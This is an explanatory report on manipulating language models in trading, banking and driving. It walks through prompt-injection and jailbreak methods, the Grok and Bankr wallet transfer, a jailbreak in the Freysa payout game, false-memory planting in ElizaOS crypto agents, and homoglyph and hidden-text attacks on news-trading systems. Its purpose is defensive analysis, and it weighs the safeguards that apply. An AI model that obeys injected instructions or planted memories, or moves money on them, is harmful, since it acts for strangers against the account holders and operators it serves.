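# Security risks of jailbreaking language models in financial systems and autonomous vehicles

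## How language models came to handle money and driving

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. When companies first adopted these models widely, they used them mostly to draft and summarise text and to answer questions, and a person decided what to do with the output. In finance and driving, models now operate with less human oversight, and sometimes with none. Brokers let models place orders, banks use them to check payments, and carmakers develop driving software from models that grew out of the same technology. Anyone who can manipulate such a model's output can try to alter an order, a payment or the way a car drives.

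An agent is a language model connected to tools so that its output causes actions. It acts through tool calls, which Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) define in *The Claws in Plain Sight* as structured output through which the model selects a tool and supplies the values the tool needs. For a bank transfer, those values include the recipient and the amount. Ordinary software, rather than the model, then carries out the request or refuses it. Most of the protection that engineers can build goes between the model's request and the software's execution of it.

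An agent differs from a chatbot largely in how hard its errors are to correct. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that people can usually check and correct a false statement. An agent with access to a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and altered data

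A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its training or instructions forbid. For example, if a bank instructs its help-desk model to discuss only banking, a customer who persuades it to write a limerick about his cat has jailbroken it, though harmlessly.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in what a model reads so that the model follows them instead of its user or operator. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the system. For example, a translation app might send a model whatever a visitor enters, along with the developer's request to translate it into French. A visitor who asks for a joke, and gets one instead of a translation, has carried out a direct injection. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive through outside content such as a web page, an invoice or a road sign. David C gives the standard harmless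 example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant has hidden text in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview. The applicant does this without access to the recruiter's system, by writing a document that the system will read.

The categories overlap. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, groups together all attacks in which the attacker is the system's main user. Within that group it reserves "jailbreak" for attempts to get around restrictions on the model's output, and "direct prompt injection" for instructions that the user adds to the more trusted ones from the application's designer. The limerick customer arguably did both. In finance and driving, it matters more who is attacking whom. A user who jailbreaks a model is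 working against the operator's rules, whereas indirect injection is a stranger's attack on the user, who may only have opened an email. If a bank has built its assistant properly, a customer who jailbreaks it gains access to little beyond his own account, but a stranger who injects instructions into it gains access to someone else's.

Tampering with input data involves no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands hidden in text will not detect it. For example, if someone warms the thermometer outside an ice-cream shop, the model that plans the next day's stock will order too much, because it is following the shop's instructions with a false temperature reading. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, treats such manipulation as separate from prompt injection. Its examples include small edits to a price series, changes to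 a few of the features that a fraud detector examines, and adjustments to a company's accounts that keep them internally consistent. A manipulated model is one whose output an attacker has steered through a jailbreak, prompt injection or altered data.

### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

Web developers faced a similar problem with databases decades ago. A visitor could type a database command into an ordinary form field, and the database would execute it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases. Parameterised queries prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can never interpret the text as a command.

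David C warns security staff against expecting the same fix to work for language models. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and computes the most likely next token. This computation has no equivalent of the database's separate slot for data.

Developers use markers to label text as coming from the system's designer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some labels priority over others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how these labels affect a model's internal activations. They built probes, simple classifiers that use those activations to estimate which speaker the model attributes text to. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect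 of the label. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct labels and 83% with all labels removed. Writing style alone was enough for nearly the same score, and when style and label conflicted, the probes' estimates followed the style.

A model's confusion about who is speaking predicts whether attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but a separate test suggests that style is a cause. When the researchers reworded one kind of attack text without changing its argument, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

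The weakness may not be permanent, although some of the literature suggests it is. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible, but the proof covers only models in which instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a separation. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes two models built differently, with 4 and 7 billion parameters and separate streams for the designer's instructions, the user's input and the model's answer. Without any training on attacks, they resisted injection better than single-stream versions trained on the same data. The result is encouraging, but it comes from benchmark tests of small experimental models, and benchmarks have been a poor guide here. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers succeeded nearly every time against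 models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

Specialists mostly agree that the models companies use now cannot be relied on to enforce their own security. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that separator marks, role labels and written warnings are worth having but do not amount to a hard security boundary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were all working on indirect injection in late 2025, and experts still considered it unsolved, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Tackle Major AI Security Threat*, which cited the Financial Times. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforce security outside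 it.

### Where models sit in trading and banking

Large banks first gave language models to their own staff. JPMorgan Chase launched an internal platform for language models in the summer of 2024, and more than 200,000 people used it within eight months. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, reports that by June 2025 the bank was still deciding case by case how much access to give the agents it planned next. BNY, the New York custody bank, was already using two agents. One validates payment instructions, and the other searches the bank's systems for vulnerabilities, writes code to fix them and then asks a human manager for approval. BNY does not give either agent broad access to company information.

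These agents were added to processes that were already heavily automated. Zeng and colleagues describe financial AI whose outputs trigger the next automatic step, such as a blocked transaction, an approved loan or a rebalanced portfolio, with few occasions for a person to intervene. Much of this automation is older statistical software rather than language models, but a language model placed at the start of such a process can have effects well beyond its own answer. A customer-service model that only answers questions can mislead a customer about a fee. If it also has a tool that changes the customer's address or sends payments, the same weakness can lead to an improper address change or payment.

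Retail trading moved faster than banking. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood opened a test version of a service that let customers link an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a separate investment account. The agent could see balances and order history and trade shares by itself, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The service uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external services. Robinhood also added a virtual credit card that an agent can use to book a flight or a restaurant table. At the time, ChatGPT could analyse a customer's financial data but not make transactions.

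Four months later, Robinhood was extending the test version to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to Roberts (2026) in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. The agents run on OpenAI and Anthropic models. A customer can type an order in plain English, or set up a routine that checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold. The agents also research shares, which involves reading news and data that other people wrote.

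Robinhood told Roberts that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for the earlier, more technical version. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. If those 150,000 accounts produced all of them, each would make about 200 a day, so the count probably includes requests for data as well as trades. The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents, but do not offer a ready-made one for people who do not program.

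It is harder to establish what systems professional trading firms run. Zeng and colleagues list proprietary data and deployment settings among the limits on their survey, and much of the evidence on models that place trades based on headlines comes from research systems. On the retail side, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, named agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 report and warned that they could act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, according to The Decoder.

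### Where models sit in vehicles

Language models used for driving must be able to process images. A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, while a vision-language-action model takes the same input and produces movements or a driving path. The best-known family of vision-language-action models is Alpamayo, which the chipmaker NVIDIA presented in January 2026. According to SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026), the Mercedes-Benz CLA was to be the first car to use it, as level 2 driver assistance on US roads within the year. At level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible.

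Mercedes's driver assistance has since become fairly ambitious. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, reviewed the company's MB.Drive Assist Pro, which lets the driver nudge the car through situations that other systems would have trouble with. It is informally labeled "Level 2++". A buyer can tell from the label who is responsible for the driving, but not what kind of model plans the path.

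That second question is often difficult to answer from public material, because the large models are mostly used before a car leaves the factory. NVIDIA offers the current version, Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters, as a development tool. Developers can use it to teach smaller models, grade their driving, or label recorded video. Carmakers can then compress it into versions small enough for a vehicle's computer, as Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* explains. An attack that works on the large model may not work on the compressed versions, so they need separate testing.

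Company announcements tend to blur how many cars a language model drives. In a 2026 press release, *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026*, the Chinese supplier DeepRoute.ai claims that more than 250,000 production vehicles have its driving systems and presents a vision-language-action model of 40 billion parameters. The vehicle count covers cars with the company's software, so it doesn't show how many the 40-billion-parameter model drives.

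Driving cars with general chatbots is still experimental. Three researchers connected leading language models to a rented Toyota Corolla and had them drive it through a course of cones in a car park. The car moved in short lurches. Walford (2026) reports the comparison in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* and ranks even the best model below Waymo's robotaxis.

Language models are also used separately as cabin assistants, which drivers talk to about the route, the music or the heating. The danger depends almost entirely on what else the car's software allows the model to control.

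### From text to consequence

Take a small firm whose agent reads incoming invoices and pays them. An attacker sends an invoice that contains, besides the amount, an instruction to pay a different account. Four things have to happen before he profits:

1. The attacker's content reaches the model.
2. The model follows it.
3. The surrounding system permits the action.
4. Nobody reverses the action in time.

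An attack on a car follows the same steps. A sign comes into the camera's view, the model changes its planned path in response, the control software accepts the new path, and neither the driver nor an emergency system corrects it in time. These steps also help in interpreting the evidence, because attacks stop at different points. The theft through Grok and Bankr in May 2026 reached a completed transfer, while an experiment in which a printed sign changes a driving model's decision mainly shows that the model followed the sign.

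Privilege separation divides a system so that the part exposed to untrusted input lacks the authority to take consequential actions. In the invoice example, one model reads the document and passes on only an amount and an account number. A different component, which never receives the document's text, holds the payment tool. David C relays a rule of thumb that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot order a transfer from the firm's account, so a model that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to either. This makes the system somewhat less convenient, because people want agents that act on what they read. It also does little against altered data, because the first model will pass on a false account number if the invoice contains one.

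Whether the model then follows the attacker depends mainly on its training and instructions, and none of the four safeguards described here acts on that step. An experiment by Dong and colleagues gives an idea of how much written instructions help. The attacker could influence a memo that the agent read, and the memo claimed that the task required certain protected details about a customer. Five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models then prepared a tool call. The models copied protected details into the call in 20 of 30 sessions with the weakest privacy instructions and in 8 of 30 with the strictest. The profiles were invented and the researchers sent nothing to anyone, so this measures what models propose, and a real system might have blocked the calls.

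The system around the model has to do the blocking, and it has three safeguards. The simplest is a fixed limit, such as a maximum order size, enforced by ordinary software outside the model. Robinhood's customers have to move money into the agent's separate account before the agent can spend it, as The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card* describes, and they can cap the size of its trades. Clever wording can't change the outcome, because the program only compares two numbers. But a manipulated agent can still waste everything up to the limit, and a cap on the size of each trade doesn't limit the number of trades.

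Human confirmation, which Robinhood offers as an option, requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect. It works better for a monthly rent payment than for a strategy that trades overnight, and it is useless for a driving model that revises its path many times a second. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the known problems of systems that keep a person in the loop, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a user may not understand a permission prompt.

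In independent checking, a separate component examines each proposed action and can stop it. In a car, a safety checker can veto or replace the driving model's planned movement, for instance because another sensor detects an obstacle in the path. In a bank, a program may compare the payee with the firm's list of known suppliers. The check must use different information from the model's, because a second model that reads the same doctored invoice may well reach the same wrong conclusion. The check must also cover every action. One of the eleven attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses succeeded against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted one by mistake, and an instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to use it.

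If all of these safeguards fail, a person may still have time to intervene. Robinhood notifies customers of every trade and lets them disconnect an agent at any time, though it acknowledges in its risk disclosure, quoted by The Decoder, that agent strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time." Syed and colleagues rate failures in managing financial accounts as significant but recoverable, a step below the irreversible harm they associate with healthcare and critical infrastructure. That seems right for a card payment, which the customer can dispute, but too optimistic for a cryptocurrency transfer, which no bank can reverse. A driver supervising a level 2 system may have a second or two to notice a wrong manoeuvre and brake.

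## The Grok and Bankr wallet transfer of May 2026

On 4 May 2026 an attacker moved 3 billion tokens out of a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. He got Grok to write a public reply, and Bankr, a trading bot that takes orders through X, treated the reply as an order and sent him the tokens. He didn't steal a password or break any encryption.

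### How Grok came to have a wallet

Bankr carries out trades and transfers that people request in plain language, often by tagging it in a post. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so a new customer can start without installing anything. Grok got its wallet this way in March 2025. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, describes how a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB for short, and the user had Bankr create it. (Privy, the company behind Bankr's wallets, tells the story slightly differently and has Grok launching the token itself.)

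A token's creator receives a share of its trading fees, and Bankr counted Grok as the creator of DRB. Within three days all the DRB in existence was worth $38 million on paper. By 14 March Grok's wallet had collected more than $600,000 in fees, and it wasn't clear what, if anything, the team at X would do with the money.

The first loss came on the day of the launch, when a user persuaded Grok to send him about 4 ether from the fees. Bankr's co-founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, then announced that the bot would stop responding to Grok. According to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, the reason was that Grok had not been designed to manage a wallet responsibly or protect its funds.

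### Who could give the wallet orders

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reproduces a post that Bankr wrote after the May transfer to explain its permission design. The wallet is tied to Grok's X account, so "whoever controls that account controls the ..." An ordinary customer's wallet is therefore about as safe as their X password. But Grok's account replies to strangers all day, largely on topics they choose, so an attacker who can get Grok to write a particular sentence doesn't need the password.

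Bankr also said that it does not hold the wallet's keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers. But BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed the transfer and sent it to the blockchain, so its software could evidently produce a valid signature once it accepted an order.

A Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique digital token that works as a sort of membership card, may have widened the wallet's rights shortly before the attack. BeInCrypto says that the attacker gave the NFT to Grok's wallet and that it activated the agent's full transfer capabilities. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) also says that the NFT expanded the wallet's transfer privileges, but describes the attacker only as having identified it there beforehand.

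There are reasons to doubt how much the token mattered. Grok's wallet had already sent 4 ether to a stranger in March 2025, before the club existed. Bankr's help pages now describe the original club NFTs as collectibles that confer no membership, though they may have conferred it in May. If the reports are right, however, a stranger could have expanded what the wallet was able to do by sending it a token.

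### From a post to a transfer

CryptoSlate reconstructed the attack from posts on X. The attacker needed only an X account, with no access to either company's systems. He sent Grok a message containing a disguised payment instruction. Grok decoded the message and posted the result in plain English, tagging Bankr, which then sent the 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address. He moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them almost immediately, and his X profile disappeared within minutes.

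The evidence for the transfer is better than the evidence for what led to it. Anyone can look up the transaction on a public blockchain, and Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* gives its reference number. But the attacker's message is gone and CryptoSlate could not examine it, so the account of its contents relies on what other users posted. Grok described the incident on X as a prompt injection, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot has no special knowledge of why it wrote an earlier reply. Bankr's explanation is more credible because it puts part of the blame on Bankr.

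BeInCrypto valued the stolen tokens at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, CryptoSlate at $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) at $200,000. The attacker may have received less, because selling 3 billion units of a small token quickly tends to push its price down.

0xDeployer said that the attacker had returned 80% of the money, leaving roughly $30,000 to $40,000 unreturned. Some reports called the remainder an informal bug bounty, a company's payment to someone who reports a security flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the entire incident theft. It said that the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If so, the recovery depended on his failure to hide his identity.

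### The confused deputy

Neither program malfunctioned in the usual sense. Grok decoded a text on request, as chatbots normally do, and nobody has reported a rule that forbade it. So it's doubtful that anyone jailbroke Grok. Bankr received an order in a form it normally accepts, from the account linked to the wallet.

Computer scientists call a program in Bankr's position a confused deputy, because someone without authority tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf. It is like a porter who holds the keys to every flat in a building and opens a door whenever the tenant phones to ask. A visitor can get in by persuading the tenant to repeat a sentence over the phone, because the porter correctly confirms that the tenant is calling but doesn't check whose idea the request was.

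A stricter identity check would not have helped Bankr, because Grok's account did post the order. Bankr needed a way to check where the words had come from. David C's rule of thumb is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. This rule would have correctly blocked the transfer, because Grok was processing text from a stranger who had no right to spend from Grok's wallet. But the rule is hard for Bankr to apply, because the finished post it receives doesn't show which words came from a stranger.

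A cruder rule that made Bankr ignore Grok's account altogether would have worked. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so the rule would have blocked hardly any legitimate orders.

### The block that went missing

According to 0xDeployer, whose statement both CryptoSlate and BeInCrypto report, an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a hard-coded block on Grok's replies. The block was meant to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. The developers later rewrote the agent and did not carry the block over.

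Reports from March 2025 support part of this story. Peaster and ForkLog both covered Bankr's decision to stop answering Grok at the time, fourteen months before the transfer, when no one yet had a reason to invent it. This was probably the same block, although the 2026 reports don't make the connection. Only 0xDeployer's word supports the claim that the block was lost in the rewrite, but the transfer does show that no such block was working on 4 May.

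The explanation is plausible because programmers often lose small safeguards when they rewrite software. An exception added after an incident can look unnecessary to a colleague who wasn't there. The usual protection is an automated test that fails if the exception is missing. Here, the test would have sent the new agent an order from Grok's account and checked that the agent did nothing.

Bankr has since put in a stricter block on Grok. It also pointed customers to optional controls that restrict the IP addresses from which their software can connect to Bankr, limit what that software may do, or stop Bankr from acting on replies on X. Only the last is relevant to the attack, since the order came through a public reply. Someone has to turn these controls on, and with no administrator at xAI, Grok's wallet would most likely have kept Bankr's default settings.

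Those default settings now include a maximum of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, wherever the order comes from, according to Bankr's help page *Protecting Your Account* as it appeared in August 2026. At that rate, moving $174,000 would take almost a year. Bankr does not say when it introduced the limits, but a $500 cap on Grok's wallet on 4 May would have stopped the transfer. Customers can also restrict payments to a list of approved recipients, with a waiting period, but this option is off by default.

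### The fourteen wallets

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets on its platform. The company suspended all transactions and promised to reimburse the losses. Bitcoinist (2026) reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet and that nobody had confirmed the total. The Merkle (2026) puts the total at $170,000 or more.

The breach came two weeks after the theft from Grok's wallet and looked like a repeat. Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr, and The Merkle reported that the attack used disguised messages. But Yu's post of 20 May, which The Merkle reproduces, attributes the explanation to a reply from Bankr's own bot. The bot is a language model and may have described the earlier theft, which had been in the news, instead of the new breach.

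Bankr's permission design also makes it unlikely that the attacker got into the 14 wallets by tricking Grok again. Posts from Grok's account control Grok's wallet, and those 14 were linked to other accounts. The attacker would have needed another flaw, and no one has described one.

Austen Allred, a tech entrepreneur, lost the ether in a wallet tied to his AI assistant project. He found no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account and concluded that the attacker had probably obtained the private keys some other way. Bankr's advice to victims fits his theory. The company told them to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware, which would do little good if the attacker had tricked an AI agent. But a cautious company might give that advice before it knew the cause. Stolen keys seem more likely on this evidence, and the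 breach shouldn't count as a case of model manipulation unless better evidence turns up.

### A game and a planted memory

Bankr had at one time protected Grok's wallet with a rule in code, whereas Freysa, a game from November 2024, left the decision to pay to the model. Its developers gave an agent about $50,000 in cryptocurrency, told it never to release the money, and charged players a rising fee for each attempt to persuade it to do so. The agent paid out $47,000 after 482 attempts, according to PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI's Achilles' Heel, Experts Say*. The winning message was plainly a jailbreak, unlike the attack on Grok. It misrepresented what the agent's payment function did, so that paying out looked like taking a deposit.

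One success in 482 attempts is an attack success rate of about 0.2%, which would be an excellent benchmark result. That low rate did not protect the pot, because a failed attempt cost a player only the fee, while a single success won the whole pot. An assessment of any model that can pay out money should consider how many attempts an attacker can afford and how much one success would yield.

Seth Geftic, of the security company Huntress, told PYMNTS that the game taught nothing new. He argued that AI that companies use in finance already had safeguards that would have blocked the trick, and that a system could pass risky requests such as withdrawals to a person. He described good practice fairly but overestimated the safeguards at least one company had built, as Bankr's customers learned a year and a half later.

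The attackers in the Freysa and Grok cases got their money as soon as the model complied. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, by Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, describes an attack that can lie dormant. It targets ElizaOS, open-source software for building crypto agents, whose bots manage more than $25 million. An ElizaOS agent consults a shared history of its conversations with all users before acting, so an attacker who can talk to the agent can plant a false record there. The researchers did this with a message on Discord, using a test network where coins have no value. When another account later asked the agent on X for a transfer, the agent sent the coins to the attacker's address.

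The victim of such an attack types a harmless request, so a filter that checks only that request will not detect the attack. ElizaOS blocked many simple injections, but it could not check where an entry in its history came from. The false entry also survives a system restart.

To measure the problem more widely, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of 166 tasks and 685 attacks, most of them about trading. Models were far more vulnerable to planted memories than to prompt injections. Defensive wording and injection detectors helped only a little, while further training the model helped substantially. Because the benchmark puts the false memory directly into what the model reads, it measures how readily a model acts on a false memory but not how easily an outsider could plant one in a given product.

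A list of approved recipients would stop this attack if the agent cannot edit the list, because the software that checks it does not use the agent's memory. Blocking one suspicious account, as Bankr did with Grok, would not stop it, because the order comes from a genuine customer.

### What an ordinary bank would have had

Much of what went wrong with Grok's wallet had little to do with language models. A bank opens an account because a customer applies for one and proves their identity, and if the customer is a company, the bank records who may sign for it. An exchange on social media led to the creation of Grok's wallet, which held a large sum before anyone had decided who should look after it. Banks also do not treat customers' public remarks as payment orders or let strangers upgrade customers' accounts. Many banks would hold an unusually large first payment to an unknown recipient until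 they had spoken to the customer.

Crypto companies could do most of this too. The documentation for Stellar, a blockchain network, describes payout software that lets a company restrict one employee to creating payments and another to approving them. CryptoSlate says approved recipients, spending limits and human confirmation would have changed the outcome on 4 May, and all three can work with a wallet as well as a bank account.

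A bank's ability to reverse a transfer is harder to copy. If a bank hears of a fraud quickly enough, it can sometimes get the money frozen in the recipient's account, and the recipient's bank should know who owns that account. The DRB community had to find the attacker on its own and then bargain with him.

The crypto cases are good evidence that a stranger's text can reach a model and that the model may act on it. A bank that builds on the same kind of model has the same weakness, but the cases offer little evidence about whether the bank's other systems would then release the money, because Bankr's allowed a payment that most banks would probably have stopped or questioned.

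A bank could still create a confused deputy problem in its own systems. Suppose one model summarises customers' emails, and a second model, which can make payments, treats the summaries as safe because they come from inside the bank. An instruction in an email could then reach the second model as if it were an internal request. Banks can address this risk by designing software that keeps untrusted text away from tools, and by asking the customer to approve the payment. Either safeguard can be lost when the software is rewritten, as Bankr's block was.

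It's hard to say how often similar thefts have happened at banks. Reporters could reconstruct this one quickly because Bankr's order and transfer were public. A bank that lost the same amount through an internal agent might tell only its regulator, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that there are none.

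## Manipulated headlines and data in language-model trading systems

The thief in the Grok case needed a model to issue a payment order. A trading model is a less direct target because it only decides what to buy or sell, and an attacker can't easily send the proceeds to his own account. But he can influence its trades without giving it an order, by altering the news it acts on.

Long before language models, people manipulated the headlines and data that human and automated traders relied on. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes a subtler attack, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to the price data that a trading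 bot receives to steer its trades in real time. That attacker needs access to the data stream, whereas anyone can publish text.

### A system that trades on headlines

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a trading system to measure how much money altered headlines would cost its owner. The system traded shares in ten large US companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla, and made at most one decision per stock per day. Each decision combined two signals. A neural network predicted the next day's price from the previous 50 days of prices and trading volumes. A language model read the day's headlines from the news vendor Refinitiv, identified the company each one was about, and scored each headline from −1 (bad news) to +1 (good news).

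The researchers ran the system on historical data from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million. It returned 7.9% over the 14 months using the price forecast alone and 19.2% using the headlines as well, so more than half of the return depended on text that other people had written.

The attacker in this scenario has no access to the trading system but knows one stock that it trades and can alter the headlines about that stock on a single day, perhaps as a dishonest editor or by intercepting the news on its way to the system. The attacker can either swap characters in the company's name for look-alikes, so that the model no longer recognises the company, or add hidden text that makes the news sound bad. Both changes are invisible to a human reader. Neither contains an instruction, so both count as altered data rather than prompt injection.

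### From a changed score to a changed position

Nine headlines about Nvidia on 1 August 2024 show how the hidden text works its way through to a trade.

1. The model scores each headline. The nine original scores average about 0.5. With the hidden text added, all nine are negative and average about −0.9.
2. The system averages the day's score with those of the previous six days. A fall of 1.4 on one day lowers this seven-day average by 0.2. The bad day stays in the average for a week, so the attack lasts longer than the attacker does.
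3. The system combines sentiment with the price forecast: score = (price weight × predicted price change) + (news weight × seven-day sentiment).
4. It compares the score with a threshold. Above the threshold it buys, and below the negative of the threshold it sells short, which is a bet that the price will fall. In between, it holds cash.
5. It puts a fixed share of its capital into each position and trades when the market opens the next day.

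To illustrate the fourth step with invented numbers, suppose both weights are 0.5, the threshold is 0.05, the predicted price rise is 1% and the seven-day sentiment is 0.15. The score is 0.08, so the system buys. If the attack lowers the sentiment to −0.05, the score becomes −0.02 and the system holds cash. Because the decision depends only on whether the score is above the threshold, a small change in sentiment usually has no effect, but it can change the whole position when the score is near the threshold.

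The look-alike characters prevent the model from linking headlines to the right stock. The model normally matched eight of the nine headlines to Nvidia, but after the change it matched none. The sentiment it assigned to the news barely changed.

### What one altered day cost

Rizvani and colleagues ran about 8,000 simulations, covering every combination of stock, day and attack. The main experiment used FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text. Look-alike characters prevented it from identifying the company in 99% of headlines and lowered the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points. Hidden text reversed the sentiment of 66% of headlines and lowered the final return by an average of 3.2 points.

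In the worst case, altered Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024 cut the return by 17.7 percentage points, to about 1.5%. The paper's abstract describes this as a fall in annual returns, but its tables give the return over the full 14 months. The same change to Nvidia's headlines a day later raised the final return by 4.6 points.

A result that depends this much on the day is probably due in large part to luck. One different trade changes how much cash is available for the next, and the attacked and clean simulations then diverge for more than a year. Luck may also explain why both attacks had their worst result on the same day, with the same stock and the same loss, though they corrupt the news in different ways. A good control would be to drop a day's headlines at random and measure how much the final return changes. The average losses are better evidence than the worst case because they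 combine thousands of simulations and are in the expected direction.

The researchers then replaced FinBERT with nine other models: two more finance models (FinGPT and FinLLaMA), Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5. Most were vulnerable. With look-alike characters, the average change in return was 2 points for GPT-5 and about 4 for the two finance models. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, did much better than the rest. Its average change was 0.5 points and its worst loss was 2 points, because it usually detected the odd characters and read the name correctly. But when hidden text did mislead o3, it reported more confidence in its score than before, so an alarm triggered by low confidence would miss the attack.

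Without an attack, o3 earned 16.8% and FinBERT earned 19.2%. One average look-alike attack would reduce FinBERT's return to about 15.5% and o3's to no less than 16.3%. On these figures, o3, the safer model, is the more profitable choice if the owner expects roughly one attack in 14 months, but not if attacks are much rarer.

### Do real firms trade like this?

In September 2025, Rizvani and colleagues surveyed finance professionals to find out whether their system resembled real ones. Of the 83 people invited, 27 replied, most of whom worked for asset managers or hedge funds. About 70% said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. Fifteen thought it somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, nine thought it very realistic and two thought it unrealistic.

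This support is modest, because the respondents chose to answer and were judging their industry rather than describing their own firm's software. Sixteen of the 27 also said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news for trading models. This makes the attack look harder, because an altered headline would have to pass through a provider first. The researchers think tampering inside a provider is unlikely.

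Firms that collect their own news from the web are more exposed. Rizvani and colleagues tested four popular programs for extracting text from web pages. Three passed on hidden text, and none corrected look-alike characters. The trading platforms QuantConnect and OpenBB and the backtesting program Backtrader didn't clean the text adequately either, and the researchers warned their maintainers. The tests covered default settings, so a careful firm could have added its own filter. The researchers wrote one that reversed all their character swaps in under a tenth of a second per headline, but it handles only the swaps they used, and an attacker can choose others.

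### False news in plain sight

An attacker may not need to hide anything if no person is reading the feed. In Wang and Saxena's test, the attacker had only a public social media account, which he used to post false news. The target was a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini that traded 15 US stocks. They counted an attack as a success if it changed the agent's decision or the size of its order. False information succeeded in 62% of runs, and two false reports about company executives succeeded every time, on every stock. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions succeeded in only 14%.

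The low figure for instructions is weak evidence about agents in general, since this one had no tools for an attacker to misuse. But it suggests that a trading firm can pass a standard prompt-injection test and still have a serious problem.

The agent accepted reports mostly because of their style. When Wang and Saxena removed the marks of credible journalism from one of the two successful reports but left its claim unchanged, the report's success rate fell from 100% to zero. A filter can't simply block text that sounds like breaking news, because it would also block genuine breaking news.

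Larger models offered limited protection. The strongest attacks changed GPT-4o's decision in 44% of cases and GPT-5's in 45%. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a false item succeeded 46% of the time when it appeared as an ordinary headline. The model had appeared immune in an earlier test, but that test labeled the same item as adversarial. The researchers had selected these attacks for their strength and tested them on three to five stocks, so the rates don't show how often an average false post would succeed.

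### Corrupting the agent's records

A trading agent also relies on its own instructions and on a record of what it owns. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) corrupted these inputs one at a time and left everything else unchanged. They divide a trading agent into market information, strategy, portfolio records and trade execution, and report attacks on the first three.

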